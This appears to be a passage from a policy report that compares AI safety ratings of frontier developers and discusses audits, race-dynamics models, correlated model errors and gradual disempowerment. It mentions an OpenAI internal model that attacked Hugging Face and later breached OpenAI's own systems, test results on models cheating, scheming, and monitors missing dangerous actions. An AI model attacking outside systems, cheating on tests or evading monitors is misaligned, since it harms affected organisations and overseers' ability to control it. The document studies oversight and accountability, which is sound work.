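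A company's conduct can also change while the documents that raters read stay the same. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face attack. The site is openly hostile to OpenAI, so its judgements need some caution, but this is a factual claim. Losing the team would not lower SaferAI's score for the Preparedness Framework.

The test results give the grades some support. OpenAI and Anthropic do well in both the tests and the grades, while xAI does badly in both. Google DeepMind is a less clear case, because it came third in the AI Safety Index but made the model with the highest cheating rate. The incidents show that a highly ranked company can still fail to control its internal models, but they are not evidence that lower-ranked companies do any better.

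### What an audit could settle

New laws should make incident records depend less on voluntary reporting by developers. The table lists the main duties that the three state laws place on large developers, as described by The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act* and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
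| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The New York law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits. California's law does not require them, and after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI asked the state's governor to add independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

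*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a White House task force had set an earlier deadline, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline covers only the six companies that signed an accord with the White House in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index are not among them.

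The companies only have to hire an auditor by that date. They face no penalty for missing it (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The pledges are voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of January, the companies are also supposed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

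An audit could check whether a company does what it says it does. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their safety frameworks into practice. The institute had no way to verify this, but an auditor with access to staff and internal records could. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the job to that of an accounting firm, which checks a company's own figures against its books. Auditors could also examine internal models, which public tests cannot cover, and search for unreported incidents.

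How much outside investigators find depends on what the company lets them see. For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published details that could not have been found without access to the company. But OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to fix the problem. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

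OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site. It invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps in what they had seen. That was to OpenAI's credit, but a shorter investigation would have relied on less complete records, and an auditor who reports after two days might not know what is missing.

In November OpenAI began a more regular arrangement, in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and what the groups may publish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to Huo's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*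 (2026).

Audits would be most useful for ratings if auditors asked every company the same questions and published the answers. An auditor who checks each company only against its own framework could give a clean report to a company with very weak rules.

Congress is considering stronger powers. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would set up a federal regulator to evaluate advanced models. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations for the evaluations. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Those tests would cover the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. But the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

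## Whether the ratings agree and whether companies respond

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study of safety frameworks share only five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The transparency index and AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, also cover all five, though the transparency index scores Google as a whole. The table shows each company's score and its rank among the five.

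| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's framework study | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1st) | 34% (1st) | 46 (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 35 (3rd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 41 (2nd) | 21% (2nd) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4th) | 21% (3rd) | 31 (4th) | 5% (4th) |
| xAI | 0.65 (5th) | 16% (5th) | 14 (5th) | 3% (5th) |

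All four put Anthropic first and xAI last, and they disagree about the three companies in between.

### Calculating the agreement

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the orders are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if the rankings are unrelated. Calculating it for the AI Safety Index and SaferAI starts with squaring the difference between each company's two ranks.

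| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | -1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 2. For n companies, the correlation is 1 - (6 × this sum) / (n × (n² - 1)). With five companies, that is 1 - 12/120, or 0.90.

The AI Safety Index has a correlation of 0.90 with the transparency index, because their rankings differ only in the order of OpenAI and Google. SaferAI and the transparency index agree less, with a correlation of 0.70. AI Lab Watch ranks the companies in the same order as the transparency index, although it concentrates on extreme risks and the transparency index mostly covers subjects like training data.

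Even figures this high are weak evidence of agreement when only five companies are ranked. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those orders match any given ranking at 0.70 or better. Two raters who ranked the companies at random would therefore reach 0.70 or better about one time in nine, and 0.90 or better about one time in 24.

The agreement also depends heavily on the companies in first and last place, Anthropic and xAI. Without them, the correlation between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI falls to 0.50. The correlation between SaferAI and the transparency index falls to -0.50, which means those two disagree more than they agree on the three remaining companies.

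Small changes in the scores can also change the correlation. Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart in SaferAI's study, as are Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's July 2026 update could have reversed either pair. The correlation with the AI Safety Index would be 0.80 if only Anthropic and OpenAI changed places, and 1.00 if only Meta and Google DeepMind did.

The choice of edition changes the result even more. SaferAI's researchers finished their assessment before February 2026, so the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index is closer in time. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1.17 and Meta 1.10, placing them fourth and last of the five. Using that order lowers the correlation with SaferAI from 0.90 to 0.70.

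The AI Safety Index and the transparency index share eight companies, which allows a slightly better test. The correlation between the two indices is 0.79, and random orders of eight companies would agree that closely less than one time in 40, so the two ratings probably agree to some extent. They differ most on DeepSeek, which ranks seventh of the eight in the AI Safety Index but fourth for transparency.

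### Raters who share their evidence

Agreement between raters is more convincing if they work independently, but these raters are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria for its safety frameworks domain, as well as evidence that SaferAI had collected. The institute's count of safety research papers builds on a list from AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman, who made that list, also co-authored the early review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues.

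This borrowing affects two of the six domains in the AI Safety Index, safety frameworks and existential safety, and the five companies rank in the same order without them. A more serious problem is that nearly all the raters read the same company documents. If a company's documents make it look safer than it is, several raters can agree on a grade that is too high.

AI Lab Watch differs from the other ratings mainly in its criteria. Stein-Perlman, who worries that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, scored seven companies in seven categories and set the weights himself. Risk assessment counted for 27 percent of the total, and preparing for models that scheme counted for 21 percent. A model schemes when it pretends to share its developers' goals while undermining safety measures. No company scored above 8 percent on preparing for scheming, and only Anthropic scored above 5 percent on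 preventing misuse.

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that many of the scores and weights were judgement calls. A reader of his announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked why, in that case, the site showed so many numbers, and the reply was that they were much better than nothing. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores don't cover what companies have done since.

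### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but 16 points lower on AI Lab Watch. Research on corporate sustainability ratings, which grade companies' environmental and social conduct, offers a way to break such a disagreement into its components.

In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from six raters and found an average correlation of only 0.54. Measurement, or how a rater judges each item, accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement. Scope, or which items a rater considers, accounted for 38 percent, and weights, or how much each item counts, accounted for 6 percent.

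For Meta and Google DeepMind, what each rating covers seems to matter most. Nearly half of Google DeepMind's lead on AI Lab Watch comes from risk assessment, where it scored 29 percent and Meta scored 1 percent. About another quarter comes from safety research, where the scores were 56 and 28 percent. Both categories give credit for work companies have already done, while SaferAI's study covers only what they promise in their frameworks.

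SaferAI's earlier ratings fit this explanation. In 2024, before it narrowed its evidence to frameworks, SaferAI rated Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta "very weak", as Chow reported. But Meta published its first framework after that rating, which may also have helped it move ahead.

Ratings also differ partly because of how raters measure. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's criteria for its safety frameworks domain, so a difference between their ratings there can't come from the choice of subject. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ in that domain. By July 2026, after both companies had revised their frameworks, Google DeepMind's grade had fallen to a C and Meta's had risen to a C-.

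Careful readers might rate the same frameworks differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest score of the twelve companies for risk modelling, 41 percent. Meta describes specific scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish, and commits to mapping how each could come about. Google DeepMind is the only company to cover all four kinds of risk that the researchers looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. A reader who cares more about covering every danger than describing each in detail could reasonably prefer Google DeepMind's framework.

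Changing the category weights could reverse the order of Google DeepMind and Meta only in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI puts Meta ahead overall, but Google DeepMind scores higher in one of the four dimensions, risk treatment, and would overtake Meta if that dimension counted for more than about 34 percent of the total instead of 25. Google DeepMind leads Meta in every category of AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead in either.

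Scope also explains why the transparency index puts Google above OpenAI. On its ten indicators about risks and mitigations, OpenAI got seven points and Google got three. If the index used only those ten, its correlation with the AI Safety Index would rise from 0.90 to 0.97.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that a rater who thinks well of a company in one category tends to score it higher in others. This could affect the AI Safety Index, in which Anthropic leads five of the six domains. Anthropic may be better in all five, or reviewers' good opinion of it in some domains may have raised its scores in others. SaferAI's ratings are less prone to this because its researchers publish a reason for each score.

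The disagreement over Meta is informative. Meta has written a fairly specific framework but has shown much less testing and research than Google DeepMind, and an average of the two ratings would hide that.

### What companies did after their grades

Ratings could improve safety by giving companies a reason to do better. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. It is hard to tell whether this has happened with AI safety.

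The best evidence that companies respond comes from the transparency index. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition disclosed information they had never made public, on an average of 16.6 indicators each (Stanford CRFM, 2024). AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each got about half of their points from this new information, according to Wan and colleagues.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024) concludes that the index "likely contributes" to improvements in transparency. This is hard to dispute for the new disclosures, because companies made them in reports written for the index. But asking for the information may have contributed more than publishing a score. Some companies might have filled in the same questionnaire for a regulator that did not rank them.

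The 2025 edition also seems to have prompted some disclosures. The share of companies that described how they protect their model weights was higher than in earlier research. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to companies that disclosed this information for the index, though the earlier research covered a different group of companies.

By then, though, most of the companies the researchers contacted did not write a report. One said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The average score also lost most of its earlier gain, partly because the indicators were stricter and the set of companies had changed.

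Among the six companies in all three editions, those that started lowest gained the most. Amazon rose from 12 points in 2023 to 39 in 2025 and AI21 Labs from 25 to 66, while OpenAI fell from 48 to 35 and Meta from 54 to 31. Very low and very high scores tend to move towards the average when someone measures again, especially with different questions, which could explain both the gains and the falls. Embarrassment over a low score could also explain the gains, but it doesn't explain why the leaders fell.

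The AI Safety Index shows even less sign of steady improvement. Seven companies appear in each of its last three editions. The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 report.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
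| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

After a year of grades, Anthropic's score has barely changed, and the average score has lost most of what it gained in 2025. The grades may still have had an effect, since scores might have fallen further without them and reviewers may expect more as models become more capable. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved, which suggests that some of the changes in scores come from the grading rather than the companies' behavior.

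A few companies published or promised something after a poor grade. The first AI Safety Index, in late 2024, gave Meta an F, as Tom's Guide reported in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, but it would probably have done so whatever its grade. In Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to publish a framework by a summit in Paris in February 2025.

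Z.ai got an F for existential safety in July 2025 and again in December, by which time it had told the institute that it was developing a plan for existential risk. In July 2026 it got another F, and the reviewers described its approach of leaving the matter to the government as "complete passivity". Announcing a plan takes little effort, so a promise like this is weak evidence that a company has changed.

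xAI responded by withdrawing. It did not answer the institute's survey for the 2026 edition, and its score fell by 0.52. The domain grades suggest that the scandal over Grok's sexualised images was not the main reason, because xAI already had an F for current harms in December. At most, a worse result hidden within that F could account for 0.12 of the fall. The largest drops were in governance, from a D to an F, and in information sharing, from a C to a D.

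The survey matters in both domains because it includes whistleblower questions and because answering it counts as an indicator. xAI's conduct may also have worsened, but a company could have seen a similar pattern if its only change had been to stop answering questions.

The leading companies have also moved away from what raters wanted. While several groups were grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios reported that reviewers described this as "moving the goalposts". Any pressure from the grades was not enough to make the companies keep the promises that could cost them the most.

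### Real change or better paperwork

When a score rises, the company may have become safer or may have learned what earns points. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, describes how American law schools changed their behaviour to rank higher in a magazine's annual ranking. Some spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some moved weaker students into part-time programmes that the ranking didn't count, or temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates to improve their employment figures.

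These schools did not need to lie, and some of the changes were expensive. But hiring a graduate for a few months doesn't make the school better at preparing students for work. Espeland and Sauder argue more broadly that a measure becomes less informative once people manage their work around it.

AI companies have similar opportunities. For the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time. They note that almost every answer from IBM copied the format of the samples. IBM's score rose by 31 points, to 95. The samples were meant to make answers easier to compare, so copying their format was not cheating. IBM also disclosed a great deal, including information on six indicators that no other company provided. But some of its advantage may come from knowing how to write an answer that earns the point.

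Meta's gains in the AI Safety Index illustrate the same difficulty. Between December 2025 and July 2026, its grades rose from D- to D+ for information sharing and from D+ to C- for safety frameworks. Its grades for governance and risk assessment each rose by one step. Its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, and its grade for existential safety remained an F.

Meta improved most in the two domains that depend most on documents. Its higher risk assessment grade is some evidence of better testing, because that grade covers tests a company has run. Its lower grade for harms is weaker evidence of decline than it appears, because the domain has two new indicators and Meta's benchmark results are missing.

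A company can also publish a final safety framework that commits it to less than the draft did, and a rater who checked only whether a final version existed would record progress. xAI got 0 out of 5 in SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024. It later published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the final version, from August 2025, omitted them. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

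A rule that a company writes down to please a rater can still be useful, because employees can cite it and regulators may be able to enforce it. California, for example, can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, regardless of why the developer wrote it. But a written rule shouldn't count as a safer practice until someone has checked that the company follows it.

### What would show that a rating made the difference

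Companies change their policies for many reasons, including new laws. Google's revised framework covers harmful manipulation, which the European Union's code of practice also lists as a risk. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the code affects what companies write. A rater who had asked for the same addition might wrongly attribute it to their own ratings.

Ratings may also affect the law. According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers drew on the first transparency index for the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. If so, the index could change companies' behaviour even if executives ignored their scores. This effect would be hard to detect by comparing rated and unrated companies, because the law would apply to both.

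Such comparisons are still worth making, and one is already possible. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised a safety framework in Seoul and had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. Of these, the Future of Life Institute had graded only Z.ai by the end of 2025, giving it an F and then a D- for safety frameworks. By July 2026 Z.ai still had no framework. The grades evidently weren't enough in this case, but we can infer little about other companies from one example.

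Raters could also compare practices within the same company. If ratings cause change, companies should improve more on the practices that raters score than on similar ones that they don't, and the improvement should start after the first score. The 55 new indicators in the transparency index's 2025 edition make this test possible. Its researchers could check whether companies scored in earlier editions disclosed more on the old subjects than on comparable new ones, after allowing for how hard each point was to earn.

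An experiment would show more convincingly whether companies respond to ratings. SaferAI suggests an improvement to every company on every criterion, 780 in all. In a future edition, it could publish a random half of these suggestions and withhold the rest for a year. If companies adopted the published suggestions more often than the withheld ones, publication would almost certainly be the cause. SaferAI might reasonably refuse to withhold advice about serious dangers, but it could limit the experiment to minor criteria.

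Even that would only show that a rating can change what companies write. To learn whether it changes what they do, someone would need access to internal records. An auditor could check when a company began running a test or gave a risk officer real authority, and whether anyone had mentioned a rating when making the decision. Interviews with employees would also help, though they may not want to admit that a bad grade persuaded them.

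## Why company grades do not add up to the risk from the whole industry

Suppose three developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all three avoid one is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1 percent, so the total risk is 5.9 percent. With ten developers at 1 percent each, the chance that all of them avoid one is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4 percent, so the total risk is 9.6 percent. Each of the ten has half the risk of any of the three and would deserve a better grade, but the total risk is higher. To match the total risk of the three, each of the ten would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.6 percent.

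These numbers are invented, and no rater claims to measure a company's chance of causing a catastrophe. But any average of company grades has the same problem. The average doesn't change when another company with average grades starts building frontier models, although the newcomer adds its own chance of an accident.

Developers' failures are unlikely to be independent. The companies train models in similar ways and rely on some of the same tests, so one undiscovered flaw could affect several of them. The industry's total risk depends heavily on how much of that risk the companies share.

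| | Three developers at 2% each | Ten developers at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever fail together | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Failures are independent | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw that hits all of them | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| All always fail together | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Shared flaws lower the total risk because they make the developers' failures overlap. The ten developers become the safer group only if shared flaws account for more than about 80 percent of each one's risk.

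Overlap also makes it more likely that every developer fails at once. If each of ten developers has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail together is practically zero when failures are independent, but 1 percent when they always coincide. This matters a lot for harm that other systems could have contained, such as a cyberattack that one company's models might have stopped after another's had failed, but hardly at all for a disaster that a single model can cause, such as an engineered pandemic.

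A developer's risk can depend partly on who else is in the industry, for example if the developer cuts its testing because its rivals have cut theirs. The discussion so far has left this out by treating each developer's risk as independent of the others.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure to cut safety when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

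A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one team cuts its level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains about 0.009. But in the half of all races that it would have won anyway, it is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.005. Since the gain is larger than the loss, both teams have reason to keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut are equal. At that level, the race ends in disaster half the time.

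With four teams, each wins a quarter of the time, which makes a team's expected loss from each cut in safety half what it is with two teams. So all four cut safety further, to 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. In general, n teams with enmity e each choose a safety level of μ / (e × n), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Halving the enmity therefore lowers the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

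Because only the winner's safety matters here, the teams' risks don't add up as they did for the three and ten developers. A rater with perfect information could work out the total risk from any one team's safety level, but could easily mistake the cause. When two more teams join the race, every team's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although no team has become less competent or more reckless. Advising one team to be safer wouldn't help it much either, because if it alone went back to 0.5, it would win about 8 percent of the time instead of 25 percent.

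Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. The table uses their formulas with enmity set to 1. A μ of 2 means that differences in capability matter twice as much as what a team can gain by skipping precautions.

| Teams | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
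| 4 | 2 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capability. Once they know everyone's capability, two teams at similar levels have a strong reason to cut corners on safety. In the model, the danger comes from knowing about capability, which companies already publish far more readily than their tests for risks, so the result is a weak argument against ratings that reward disclosure.

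More teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take chances in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

### What later models change

The 50 percent figure comes from the chosen settings and is not a forecast. In Armstrong's model, teams decide once, never see what the others chose, and always lose if their score is lower than another team's. Changing these assumptions changes some of the conclusions.

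Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing for a dangerous military technology when a small lead may not be enough to win. They found that making everyone's capabilities public is safer than each state knowing only its own, unless small leads are very likely to decide the race. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger between states that discover they are close.

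Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, mostly agree with Armstrong about the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm even if it stopped racing, so it may as well try to win.

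Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the more hopeful result that fear of a shared disaster can stop a race without any law. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can watch the other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of that research. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. If the danger of a disaster is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. In between, either can happen.

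The firms may accept a great deal of danger before they prefer to slow down. Suppose, for illustration, that both firms' profits would grow 10 percent a year at full speed, and that safety research can keep up with development at half that speed. Slowing to half speed would lower their profit growth by about 5 percentage points. By the model's formula, the two firms together would prefer this to racing only if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above about 5 percent. At 4 percent, they would race even if they trusted each other completely. Everyone else stands to lose far more than two companies' profits, and would want the firms to slow down at a much lower risk.

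Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong about information. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities until it releases them, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This is a reason for ratings to cover models in internal use.

Competition can even make firms too slow to release products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may hold back a product to learn from its rivals' mistakes. In their model, firms are more likely to race to the bottom when their technologies are similar.

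Nobody has tested these models on real developers, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half. Unsafe choices had a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

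The groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. Players who were behind also took more risks, but that result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

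The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the experiment gives modest support to the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness. It did not test whether a shared catastrophe would restrain them, because a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Laggards may also behave differently in other settings. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

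A company's grade may not last if its conduct depends on its competitive position. A company that is careful while it leads could become careless after falling behind, and raters who grade its present practices would have no warning.

### Power in the hands of a well-run company

In Armstrong's model, the safest race has one team, because a team without rivals has no reason to cut precautions. But if that team succeeds, it alone controls a very powerful technology.

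A company could test its models thoroughly, protect whistleblowers, secure its model weights against theft and earn an A in every domain of the AI Safety Index. If it also had the only highly capable AI in the world, governments and other businesses would have to accept its terms, and its next chief executive would inherit the same power. Good security would even help it stay ahead by keeping its technology from competitors.

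The index considers whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit, which may affect how the company uses its power but not how much power it has. The Future of Life Institute lists concentration of power among the harms that are often hard to measure or attribute to particular companies. Attribution is hard because a company's dominance depends on how its rivals are doing as well as on its own conduct.

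Large companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and then use that influence to become wealthier, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes. The paper gives the example of the tobacco industry, which did this for decades without any advanced technology.

Merging developers would weaken the race but concentrate power, so a policy that reduces one danger may increase the other. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government efforts to slow AI would mainly protect the leading firms. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophic accident is and how much one trusts the winner, and a company's grade can't settle either question.

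### Many users, one mistake

When many organisations rely on the same model, they can all make the same mistake. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a model can do harm even if the model is better than what it replaces.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the next name on the list the first firm used. A separate evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion, which might have corrected an error in the ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does, even though both would hire better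 people on average if neither used it.

Buying from different companies does not fully solve the problem, because their models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was more common among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

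Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of that gap is reasonable, since poorly qualified applicants should get fewer interviews than chance would give them. The models in the study are now old, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

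If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent forecasters as N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ). In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents on models from different families, with a correlation of about 0.40, were equivalent to 2.2.

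Some published correlations exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It defines an error as the forecast minus what happened, and all three models forecast the same events. If two careful forecasters both give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, both are wrong by 90 percentage points, even if neither has a blind spot.

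*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a hiring market in which shared mistakes seem to do limited harm to overall welfare. They may do more harm in safety work, which often relies on one model to catch another's errors. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of an agent's dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent of those actions get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 10 percent do and the second monitor is useless. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used one model to mark another's answers, because the marker accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

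A rater who tests one company's model can measure how often it fails, but not how many hospitals, banks or monitors would fail with it. A good grade may attract more users to the same model. SaferAI's peer ceiling has a similar drawback, because if every company adopted its rivals' best practices, each would probably become safer, but their remaining weaknesses would be more alike.

### Losing influence without an accident

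Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger they call gradual disempowerment, which could happen without an accident, an attack or a company seizing power. David Krueger, one of the co-authors, also grades companies for the AI Safety Index.

The argument starts from the fact that economies and governments need people. Wages make up about 60 percent of US economic output, and consumer spending drives about 70 percent of it. Businesses make what people want partly because people earn money by working and then spend it. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. People also have influence through voting and boycotts, but much of their influence comes from being needed as workers, consumers and taxpayers.

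If AI does most of the work better and more cheaply, that source of influence weakens. A firm that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that can tax AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. People might stay rich for a time but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, they could lose access to land and energy that AI systems use more profitably.

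Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens would come to depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They suggest other measures, such as requiring human oversight of important decisions, but expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Such limits cost money, so companies will look for ways around them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't.

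Every developer could get top grades while people lost influence to AI systems. Each system could do exactly what its customer asked, and the loss would come from millions of customers' decisions to use these systems. Better safety might even speed this up, because people will hand more work to a system they can trust.

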